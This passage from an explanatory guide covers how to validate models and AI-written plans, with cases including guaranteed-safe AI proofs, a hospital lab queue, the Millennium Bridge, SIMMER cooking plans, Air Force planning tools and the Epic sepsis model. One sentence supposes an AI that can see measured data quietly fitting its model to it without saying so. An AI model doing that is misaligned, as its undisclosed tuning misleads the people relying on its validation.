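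This method has a logical problem because it treats two statements as equivalent if each provably implies the other, and any two proved theorems meet that condition. The trivial statement about temperatures "implies" the extreme value theorem because the theorem is true anyway. The prover has only 30 seconds for each question, so it may not find such irrelevant proofs. But then the result depends on the prover being weak, and a better prover could make the check worse. The reported score is therefore hard to trust for statements that are true but do not match the request.

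### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want mathematical proofs that an AI system will not cause harm. The best-known proposal, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model.

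Suppose a robot carries samples through the hospital at 1 metre a second and brakes when it detects an obstacle 0.6 metres ahead. In the world model, obstacles stand still and the brakes slow the robot by at least 1 metre a second every second. Its stopping distance is then at most

1² / (2 × 1) = 0.5 metres

The proof shows that the robot never hits an obstacle if the floor has the grip assumed in the proof. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot needs a full metre to stop and will hit the obstacle. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the wet floor.

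Critics object that nobody can specify the physical world well enough for such proofs to mean much. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification that proofs apply to symbols, while real environments are too complex to model in detail and too hard to measure precisely. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI helping someone make a biological weapon, an accurate model of the world would have to cover human bodies and behaviour.

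Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious without being exact, by using ranges instead of single values, and that a proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. If the hospital's model allows for braking as weak as 0.4 m/s², the stopping distance is at most 1.25 metres, so a robot that starts braking 1.3 metres away is safe on the wet floor too. Engineers can also monitor the system and switch it to a safe mode when observations fall outside the model.

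This is a good reply for the robot, where safety depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure. It is much less convincing for an AI system that advises millions of people, because nobody knows which quantities to include or how far they could vary. A model with ranges wide enough to be safe might rule out every useful action.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The best precedents are still in software, where engineers can describe the relevant world far more completely. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that even there, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, had to revise the specification many times to make it match the behaviour they intended.

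Finding the proofs is becoming easier. In *Formal Conjectures*, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean proved 68 of 100 statements, half of which were research-level results that mathematicians had already established. But better provers do not make the world model more accurate. Before relying on the robot's proof, the hospital would still have to measure how well the brakes work on a wet floor.

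## Checking the assumptions and the input data

A model can match the request exactly and still leave out something that determines the outcome, as the laboratory plan left out the morning rush. Conceptual validation means looking for such gaps and judging whether the model's assumptions are good enough for the decision. A team can do this before running a field test or spending any money.

In a handbook that accompanies its modelling standard, NASA (2026) places this review after the model is designed and before it is built, and wants the customer to take part. If an AI has already written the program, the review is still worthwhile because the AI can usually change an assumption in minutes.

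### Finding what the laboratory plan left out

The manager starts by asking the AI to list all the model's assumptions, including anything it leaves out. The manager then ranks them. Nuclear engineers have a formal method for this, the phenomena identification and ranking table, which rates each phenomenon by how much it affects the result and how well people understand it. Phenomena that matter most and are least understood get attention first.

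| Assumption | Effect on the mean morning wait if it is wrong | What the manager knows |
|---|---|---|
| Samples arrive evenly | Possibly large | Only the daily average |
| The analyser never stops | Large on any day when it stops | Little, as nobody has read the service log |
| Each sample takes six minutes | None until the time exceeds 6 minutes 40 seconds | A lot, as staff have timed it |
| The analyser takes samples in order of arrival | Very small, because order mainly changes which samples wait | A lot |

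The manager then varies the doubtful assumptions. If the analyser stops for an hour at 07:00, nine samples pile up even with steady arrivals, and the queue then shrinks by only one an hour. The mean morning wait that day is 51 minutes. A stoppage like this once a month adds less than 2 minutes to the monthly average, but one every morning, such as for routine servicing, would be reason enough to buy a second analyser.

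Varying one assumption at a time can understate the risk. With steady arrivals, the stoppage leaves 7 samples waiting at 10:00. The morning rush without a stoppage leaves 12. Together they leave 22, more than the sum of 19, because the rush uses up the spare capacity the analyser needs to catch up after the stoppage.

The manager could also test the assumption of steady arrivals by asking for a rival model that keeps the average of 9 samples an hour but lets them arrive at random. The mean wait is then 27 minutes instead of zero, according to the queueing formula used earlier. The manager doesn't yet know which model is closer to the truth, but the gap between the two waits is far larger than the 10-minute allowance, so the arrival pattern needs investigating. The rival has to differ on a doubtful assumption, because five AI models that all assumed steady arrivals would all give a wait of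 zero.

Finally, the manager asks people who work in the laboratory. "When is the queue longest?" is a more useful question than "Is 9 an hour right?", to which they would truthfully say yes. The answer to the first question would be that the wards take blood first thing and the samples all arrive from seven, which exposes the mistake in the plan. Staff may be vague about numbers, so the manager should still count arrivals by the hour before putting 14 into the model.

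This procedure can't prove that nothing is missing, and it is hard to notice a dominant factor that nobody has thought of. But a longer list of phenomena is not always better. NASA cites the view that a model's predictive power depends on identifying the dominant factors, not on completeness. The laboratory model, for example, can ignore the colour of the tubes.

### The London Millennium Bridge

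On 10 June 2000, up to 100,000 people crossed a new footbridge over the Thames, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. The deck swayed sideways so much that people held on to the balustrades, and the bridge closed two days later. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from the design firm Arup, reports that the bridge's vertical movement stayed within the limits the design had predicted.

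In Building's *Not with a bang but a wobble*, the engineer Roger Ridsdill Smith said that two Arup teams had worked independently and reached the same figures, and that another firm, Mott MacDonald, had then examined the scheme. These were good checks of the arithmetic, but they could not reveal a force that everyone had left out.

Before 2000, bridge engineers paid little attention to sideways vibration from walkers. A walker pushes sideways with about a tenth of the vertical force, and engineers assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would largely cancel. Arup's designers had allowed for some sideways force on London's Millennium Bridge, but not for the way walkers respond to a moving deck, which makes the force grow as the sway grows.

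To measure this force, Arup had people walk on moving surfaces in two university laboratories, then tested crowds on the bridge itself, beginning with 100 people in July 2000. The results fitted a simple formula:

F = K × V

where F is the average sideways force from one walker, V is the sideways speed of the deck and K is a constant. Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, later proposed a K of 300 newtons for each metre per second.

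The formula explains why the sway appeared so suddenly. Every bridge has some damping, which resists movement and makes a sway die away. Suppose a bridge has a deck that moves sideways as one piece, and its damping resists with 30,000 newtons at one metre per second. At that speed, 100 walkers push with 30,000 newtons in the direction of the movement and cancel the damping. A sway therefore dies away with 99 walkers on the deck, but with 101 it grows until they can no longer walk normally.

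Arup considered making the bridge stiffer, so that it would sway too fast for walkers to drive it, but the centre span would have needed more than ten times its original sideways stiffness. The engineers added damping instead, including 37 devices that resist movement by forcing fluid through a narrow gap. They designed for 2 people per square metre, while the peak on the opening day was 1.3 to 1.5.

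The Millennium Bridge's engineers also tested a few dampers before installing the rest. *Three hundred test Millennium Bridge solution* (Bridge Design & Engineering, 2000) reported that 300 Arup staff took part in the final test in December 2000. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) reported that the prototype performed as the analysis had predicted. The bridge reopened in February 2002. *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges* (Roberts, 2005) estimated that the repair cost $7 million.

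Researchers have since disputed why the walkers pushed as they did. Arup said that people find it more comfortable to walk in time with a slight sway, so their pushes line up and increase the sway. In 2008 John Macdonald of the University of Bristol argued that people don't need to walk in time to drive the sway. The Royal Society's *Scientist solves first day wobbles for Millennium Bridge* (2008) describes his models, in which people who step at random still drive it by how they place their feet to keep their balance.

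Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, support this view with a review of about 30 bridges that found little evidence of synchronized footsteps. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. They argue that the sway causes people to walk in step. The sway could start without synchronized footsteps because two people's sideways pushes may cancel only until the deck moves beneath them. If it moves left, one person's supporting leg leans more and the other's leans less, so their pushes no longer cancel and the difference acts in the direction of the movement.

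The repair works under either explanation because Arup based it on the measured force. The cause matters more for preventing the problem elsewhere. Telling a crowd to break step might prevent the sway if synchronized steps started it, but would not be enough if the newer explanation is right.

Ridsdill Smith said that nobody could have foreseen the problem. That seems too generous. Crowds had already made a German footbridge sway in 1972 and the Auckland Harbour Bridge in 1975, and a 1993 study had described the same effect on a Japanese bridge. In Arup's defence, few bridge engineers knew of these cases, and Ingenia notes that none of the published descriptions gave the size of the force. A search of past incidents could not have supplied that figure, but it could have led Arup to place sideways forces near the top of a ranking table, as important and poorly understood, and so to run a crowd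 test before the opening.

### Latent failures in AI cooking plans

AI-written plans often leave out things that any experienced person would know. Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested this in *SIMMER* by giving six language models 100 cooking tasks and asking for plans of simple actions, such as "grab the knife". A program then stepped through each plan in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects.

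This program also tracks side effects, unlike the plan validators described earlier. If a plan calls for slicing raw chicken on a board and then cutting salad vegetables on it, every step is possible, but the program marks the board and then the vegetables as contaminated. It reports a latent failure if the vegetables reach the plate uncooked.

The researchers tried two remedies. In Self-Refine, the model reviewed its draft against a checklist. In counterfactual foresight, the model had to predict the effects of each action before adding it to the plan. The table shows how many of the 100 plans failed.

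| Model | Any failure: no remedy | Self-Refine | Foresight | Latent failure: no remedy | Self-Refine | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 65 | 46 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 73 | 76 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 56 | 48 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 46 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 74 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 46 | 39 | 37 |

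Without a remedy, at most 17% of a model's plans were free of error, and between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure. The first figure looks worse than it is because many plans failed by ignoring the rule that the simulated cook can hold only one object at a time. A person using both hands could have followed some of them. The latent failures are more worrying because a person who followed those plans could make somebody ill.

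Lu and colleagues report that foresight cut the number of latent failures per plan by up to 72%. However, the simpler review left slightly fewer plans with at least one latent failure for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also let these two models reason more when using foresight than in the original test, which may account for part of the gain.

The most useful part of the foresight prompt was probably its list of hazards, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables. GPT-5.4's latent failures stayed at about 1.1 per plan when it only had to track the state of the kitchen, but fell by half when it only had to check for hazards. So the remedy depends on somebody already knowing the hazards, which is harder in a field less familiar than cooking.

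Two methods that let the model see the state of the kitchen after each step nearly eliminated impossible steps, but latent failures rose to between 1.9 and 2.0 per plan.

*SIMMER*'s verdicts depend on how accurate and complete its model of a kitchen is. GPT-5.4 drafted most of the rules and the researchers corrected them. The published procedure ends by checking for contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and for appliances left on. A plan that served peanuts to a guest with an allergy would pass. The paper gives forgotten baking powder as an example of a latent failure, but the procedure includes no explicit check for missing ingredients. A clean result therefore means only that a plan avoided the hazards the researchers included. The tests date from March 2026, and newer models may well do better.

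### Expert judgment of AI battle plans

When nobody can write down all the rules, experts can review the plans instead. In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with military staff in a series of planning experiments. In the second, staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. But a general explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle flaws, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

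The Department of War gave a more favorable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" and saying that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Both accounts could be true, since people make planning mistakes too. But the software's speed makes the remaining errors harder to manage. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and even if 97% of 6,000 were sound, someone would have to find the 180 unsound ones.

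In the third experiment, evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Everyone worked with unclassified substitutes for the real data. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it. Producing options is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

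The comparison also sets the best of six tools against the human participants as a group. A fairer comparison would include the other five tools or use the best human team. Even so, the result is impressive and suggests that a good tool can help staff who face an unfamiliar problem and have too much to read.

The missions were hypothetical, so the evaluators could judge only whether each plan looked workable, and the 97% figure is not a mission success rate. Suppose the briefing gives a jammer an 80% chance of blocking an enemy radar when the true chance is 40%. A planner who trusts the briefing will rely on the jammer, and an evaluator who trusts it will approve the plan. They would need measurements of the jammer's performance to find the error. Similarly, a panel of experienced managers might have approved the one-analyser plan if they had seen only the daily average.

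### Where the input data came from

Even a model with sound assumptions will give wrong answers if its data are wrong. Data pedigree is the history of a set of data: who recorded it, when, how, in what units, and what anyone has done to it since. NASA uses "data pedigree" for data that modellers use to build or validate a model, and "input pedigree" for data that users enter when they run it. Much the same questions apply to both.

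Suppose the laboratory manager, now aware that arrival times matter, gives the AI a log of when the analyser finished each sample. The log shows 10 samples an hour from 07:00 to 17:00 and fewer overnight. The AI treats these as arrival times and concludes that arrivals never exceed 10 an hour, so one analyser can just keep up. This conclusion is wrong even though every entry is accurate, because the analyser can't finish more than 10 samples an hour, so the log would show no more than 10 even in an hour when 14 arrived.

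Misread units caused the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999. *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* (Los Angeles Times) reported that Lockheed Martin, which built the $125 million spacecraft, had supplied data in pound-seconds, a unit for the total push from a thruster firing. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory read the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigation software underestimated the effect of the firings on the spacecraft's path by that factor.

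The specification for the data file required newton-seconds, so this was also a verification failure. But testing each company's calculations separately might not have exposed the error, because the number 10 was right in one unit and looked plausible in the other. Running a firing of known size through both programs would have revealed the mismatch. SpaceNews reported the investigation board's finding that the lack of complete end-to-end verification of the navigation software contributed to the loss. AI-written analyses run the same risk whenever one program passes a number to another without its unit, and the simplest protection is to store the unit with the number.

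Data that were accurate when recorded can also be wrong by the time they are used. This may have happened before a strike in the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. The company says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public record does not establish what part the software played in choosing the target, or whether anyone checked how old the information was.

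### Asking an AI to look for faults in the data

AI systems can find many data faults, but they do so more reliably when asked to look for them. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) tested language models on raw data with hidden problems, such as unconverted units or missing sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally mentioned about 74% of the problems. When its instructions told it to plan for hazards before starting work, it mentioned about 90%.

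Most of the gain came from planning and more reliable answer formatting. Having the model criticize its work and try again accounted for only about 6% of the gain. The scoring program looked for key phrases in the model's written answers, so a higher score for mentioning problems does not mean the model handled them all correctly.

The laboratory manager could therefore ask the AI to list possible faults in the log before it calculates anything. A capable system might notice that the hourly count stays at exactly 10, the most the analyser can process, for ten hours, and ask whether the times are for arrivals or finished tests. The log alone may not show which, but a technician could answer immediately.

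## Comparing predictions with field data

Once a technician has supplied the real arrival times, the laboratory manager can use them in the model instead of assuming a steady 9 samples an hour. The corrected model predicts a mean morning wait of 36 minutes. The next check is to compare this prediction with waits measured in the laboratory. Mistakes are easy to make in this comparison, and most of the common ones make a model look better than it is.

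### Designing the comparison

The manager should record both the accuracy requirement and the prediction before looking at any measured waits. People who already know the answer tend to search hard for mistakes when the model's prediction differs from it, and to stop searching when the two match. An AI system that can open the log of waits might fit the model to it without mentioning this, so the manager should not give the AI access to the log until the prediction is recorded.

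The test also needs data that wasn't used to build or calibrate the model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that medical models often look excellent on the data used to develop them and do much worse on separate data, even from the same population. NASA's remedy is to tune the model on part of the data and test it on the rest. With records of 32 mornings, the manager could tune the model on 16 and test it on the other 16.

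Splitting one set of records at random may not be enough, though. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI model that predicted hip fractures from X-ray images. It scored 0.78 on images held back at random, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.52 when its developers compared patients with and without fractures who matched on age, pain and similar factors, and on details such as the model of scanner. The AI had apparently relied on clues such as the scanner, which were still present in the randomly chosen test images. For the same reason, the laboratory manager would learn more from 16 mornings in a later month than from 16 picked at random from the same month.

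Test conditions have to match the decision. The hospital wants shorter waits on ordinary mornings, so a log from a holiday week or from quiet afternoons would be a poor test. NASA's list of conditions to consider includes emergencies, maintenance, unexpected actions by operators and transitions between states. If the analyser never broke down during the 16 mornings, the comparison does not test the model's predictions for mornings when it does.

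Sometimes nobody can measure the quantity that matters. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a glacier in Greenland. Modellers might calibrate to the present speed of the ice surface and validate against the past decade's movement of the grounding line, where the ice starts to float. But they want to predict how much ice the glacier will have lost by 2100. Each step requires a harder prediction and has less data to support it.

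Finally, measurements contain errors, and Hemez calls measurements without error bounds meaningless. In the laboratory, staff scan each sample when they pick it up from the delivery tray. If a sample sits in the tray for 4 minutes first, the log understates its wait by 4 minutes, and collecting data on more mornings won't correct the error.

### From single parts to the whole system

Engineers usually build up to the full comparison in steps. Hemez lists three kinds of test: separate-effect tests, which examine one phenomenon at a time; integral tests, which combine several; and full-system tests. The researchers in the composite-plate work described earlier wanted to predict the damage from a projectile. They started by checking how an undamaged plate vibrates, which depends on its shape and materials but not on the much harder physics of fracture.

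For the laboratory, the steps might look like this:

| Level | Test | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Single part | Time the analyser on 100 samples | The machine needs more than six minutes |
| Single part | Count arrivals in each hour | The rush is bigger than 14 an hour |
| Parts together | Deliver 14 samples in one hour and watch the queue | Staff load urgent samples first, or leave gaps between samples |
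| Whole system | Log every wait on ordinary mornings | Breaks, breakdowns and repeat tests lengthen the queue |

Faults are easier to locate at the lower levels because there are fewer possible causes. NASA adds that a team can then "lock down" the parts of the model that have passed and concentrate on the rest. But tests at the lower levels can't replace the full test. Separate tests of an empty footbridge and of people walking on solid ground would not have revealed the problem at the Millennium Bridge, which arose only when the walkers and the moving deck affected each other.

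The best referent for the full test is the real system, working in its real surroundings, over the whole range of conditions in which people will use the model. NASA gives the example of a model that predicts how much current the International Space Station's solar arrays produce when other parts of the station shade them. The model used a simplified shape for the station and made little allowance for light reflected from nearby hardware. Engineers compared its output with the current the arrays produced in orbit and with video stills of the shadows, and found good agreement. This is stronger evidence than a test on the ground, where the lighting would have been artificial.

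A good referent must also measure the right thing, independently of the model. For example, if the laboratory's software estimates a wait by multiplying the number of samples in the queue by six minutes, its log shares an assumption with the model and will tend to agree with the model's predictions. NASA wants engineers to check referent data as rigorously as they check the model.

### Sixteen mornings at the laboratory

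The manager logs the mean wait on each of 16 ordinary mornings. The average is 45 minutes, with a standard deviation of 12, so the model's prediction of 36 is 9 minutes too low. But another 16 mornings would give a slightly different average. The standard error measures this variation:

12 / √16 = 3 minutes

For 16 measurements, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.13 standard errors either way:

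9 ± 2.13 × 3 = 2.6 to 15.4 minutes

The manager required the prediction to be within 10 minutes of the true mean. The model would pass if the whole interval were below 10 and fail if the whole interval were above 10. This interval includes 10, so the result is undecided even though the estimated error of 9 minutes is within the limit. The manager needs data from more mornings.

How many more mornings the manager needs to log depends on the true gap. If it is 6 minutes, a total of about 40 mornings should be enough for a pass. If it is 13, about 64 should be enough for a failure. If it is 9, the interval will not fall below 10 until the manager has logged more than 550 mornings, which would take a year and a half. In that case, it makes more sense to find out why the model's predictions are too low.

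The interval covers only the variation between mornings, and it assumes that the 16 mornings were typical and that one did not affect the next. It does not include the 4 minutes that samples might spend in the tray. Adding them would raise the measured mean to 49 minutes and the gap to 13, so the best estimate would be that the model fails. Watching the tray for ten minutes could be more useful than logging for another month.

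The same data give much clearer evidence that one analyser is not enough. On these figures, the true mean wait is probably between 38.6 and 51.4 minutes, and the doctors' limit is 20 minutes. This conclusion does not depend on the model. The manager still needs the model to compare remedies, because nobody can log the waits for a machine that the hospital does not own.

### Comparing whole distributions

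Two sets of waits can have the same mean and still be very different. The table shows the waits a model predicted for four mornings and the waits staff measured, with each set sorted from shortest to longest.

| | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predicted (minutes)** | 34 | 35 | 37 | 38 | 36 |
| **Measured (minutes)** | 16 | 26 | 46 | 56 | 36 |
| **Gap (minutes)** | 18 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 13.5 |

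The area metric, which Scott Ferson, William Oberkampf and Lev Ginzburg set out in 2008, captures this difference. For any wait x, let F(x) be the share of predicted waits that are no longer than x, and let S(x) be the same share of the measured waits. Plotting both shares against x gives two rising curves, and the metric is the area between them:

d = ∫ |F(x) − S(x)| dx

The result, d, is in the same units as the data, here minutes. When both lists are the same length, d is the average gap between their values when paired in sorted order. In this example d = 13.5 minutes, even though the means are equal.

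Whether 13.5 minutes matters depends on the decision. The model is fine if the doctors only care about the average wait, but it is a poor guide to mornings with long waits, because it never predicts a wait above 38 minutes and the longest actual wait was 56.

The area is never smaller than the difference between the means, so for the 16 mornings it must be at least 9 minutes. With only a few measurements, even a perfect model will show some area by chance, so a team should work out how much to expect before concluding that the model is wrong. The manager's 10-minute allowance applied to the mean, so a requirement for the area would need its own figure.

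### Why correlation and significance tests mislead

A high correlation shows that predictions rise and fall with the measurements, but not that the two are close. Suppose the true waits on three mornings are 24, 36 and 48 minutes, and a model predicts 6, 9 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but the predicted mean is 9 minutes when the true mean is 36. If the hospital relied on the model, it would keep one analyser under the manager's rule.

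EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The model ranked patients about equally well throughout, generally giving higher risks to those who died, but its predicted death rates became less accurate. It predicted 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% by the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%. A surgeon could still have used it to judge which of two patients was at greater risk, but by then the risk it gave a patient deciding whether to have the operation was, on average, almost three times too high.

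A statistical test that finds no significant difference is not good evidence either, because an inaccurate model is more likely to pass when there is less data. If the manager had logged only 4 mornings with the same average and spread, the interval for the gap would have run from about −10 to 28 minutes. That interval includes zero, so the difference would not have been significant, and someone could have carelessly reported that the model agreed with the data. With 16 mornings, the same 9-minute gap is significant. With 1,000 mornings, even a 1-minute gap would be significant, though it would make no difference to the hospital.

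Published research makes this mistake too. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* treats a non-significant result as a sign of good agreement between predicted and observed outcomes, although one of its two validation groups had only 73 patients. (The study also plotted predicted risks against observed ones, which is more informative.)

Checking whether error bounds overlap also favors vague predictions, and NASA suggests it only as a quick first look. In Hemez's plate example, the measured frequency was 274.1 ± 2.9 hertz and the predicted frequency was 281.2 ± 19.8 hertz. The whole measured range lies inside the predicted range, but a prediction with wider error bounds would have overlapped even more easily. A better criterion sets a maximum error and a level of confidence, as in NASA's example of "99 percent confidence that the error is less than 1 percent".

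### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly. In 2018, the US software company Epic Systems released a model that regularly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis so that staff can act early. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, with 2,552 cases of sepsis. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is unrelated to the area metric. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It identified only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient did not get antibiotics on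 time.

Much of the disagreement came from the referent, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the ones that US health agencies use. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that saw only the 0.83 figure could not have known which definition Epic had used.

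The timing of the predictions matters even more. A warning is most useful before doctors have noticed anything, but the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used 77,582 stays at the same hospital to calculate accuracy at three cut-off points.

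| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that clinicians were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model, tested on the same patients, looks very good in the top row and slightly worse than chance in the bottom row. Part of the drop may occur because early predictions are based on fewer test results. But a hospital that buys an early-warning system has to rely on early predictions, so the bottom row most closely matches the intended use.

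Other hospitals also got disappointing results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using scores the model produced in real time after each system installed it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86.

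| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts to check for each case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 21 |

This time the field data supported the developer's figures. The new version also beat the old one at every site, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the AUC does not show how much work the alerts create. Sepsis is uncommon, so even an accurate model produces many false alarms, and staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The sites' alert thresholds differ so much that a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan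 but not at the other three.

The referent is still imperfect. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it could not include untreated cases. The alerts were also live, so an alert could have prompted a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which would have helped the patient count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They also had to exclude up to 30% of sepsis cases at one site because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

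By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organizations were still using the old one.

### An AI-managed farm plot

Field tests of complete AI-written plans are rarer than tests of predictions, but there is a good one in farming. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln runs a contest called Testing Ag Performance Solutions (TAPS), in which teams choose the seed, fertilizer, irrigation and other inputs for plots in the same field. Because the plots share a site and a season, weather accounts for less of the difference in results than it would on separate farms.

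The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT-4o made the growing decisions for one entry. Its yield ranked in the top third and was significantly higher than the average for farmer-managed plots. But it did not rank first for profit or input efficiency, and it used irrigation water less efficiently than average. The AI sometimes lacked information about the cost of irrigation, which any planner needs to judge whether extra grain is worth the extra water.

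Judged by yield alone, the plan would have been a clear success. But the highest yield does not always bring the highest profit, as contests between human teams show. Nebraska Extension's *Top Farm Management Strategies Recognized at Ninth Annual TAPS Awards* (2026) lists the winners of six competitions in 2025. The team with the greatest yield was also the most profitable in three of them. Farmers deciding whether to follow an AI's plan usually care about profit, and yield is a weak substitute for it.

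The profit figure is a flawed measure of the AI's performance because people decided when to sell the grain, and their simple selling decisions held down the returns. The researchers also adjusted some of the AI's recommendations. The study therefore tested a plan that people and an AI produced together, and one entry can't show how much each contributed to the result.

A later attempt may have gone better. *AI Supports Smarter Crop Management* (2026), a Farms.com article, says that Nipuna Chamara, who worked on the study, used a newer AI system with access to live weather and market data in the 2025 contest. It says his team placed first for corn yield at the Mead site, up from seventh in 2024. However, Nebraska Extension lists a different team as the yield winner in the irrigated corn contest there, so the claim needs checking against the full results. The article also says the AI's advice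 to lock in corn prices early improved profitability, but it gives no profit figure.

### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* that no one can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They used both words in a stronger sense than engineers do, taking "verify" to mean establishing that a model is true.

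Their argument starts from the fact that natural systems are open. Nobody can measure every property of the rock beneath a valley or know everything that will flow in and out of it, so modellers have to fill the gaps with assumptions. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the theory or in any of these assumptions. Even a successful prediction does not prove the model true, because two errors may have cancelled or a different model might have predicted the same thing.

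In the laboratory example, the manager could make the model match the measured mean wait of 45 minutes either by raising the morning arrivals from 14 an hour to 15 or by slowing the analyser from 6 minutes a sample to about 6 minutes 26 seconds. Both versions fit the average, but they give different predictions for the faster machine, which handles 12 samples an hour. Installing it would cut the mean wait to 15 minutes if the old analyser is slower than assumed, but only to 22.5 minutes if more samples are arriving. The doctors would accept only the shorter wait.

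Audits of old groundwater forecasts support the argument. Leonard Konikow of the US Geological Survey checked a 1960s model of two basins in central Arizona, calibrated on about 40 years of water levels. Over the following decade, levels generally fell less than the model had predicted, partly because people pumped less water than the modellers had assumed. Another model, calibrated on one year of data from the early 1970s, predicted that groundwater in the Arkansas River valley in Colorado would become steadily saltier. Konikow and Mark Person examined samples from 1982 and found no significant long-term rise in salinity. One year of data had been too little to distinguish a trend from a temporary change.

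Anyone who planned a water supply around the Arizona forecast relied on its guess about pumping as well as on the model. Excusing the model because the guess was bad is fair to the modellers, but it doesn't help those planners.

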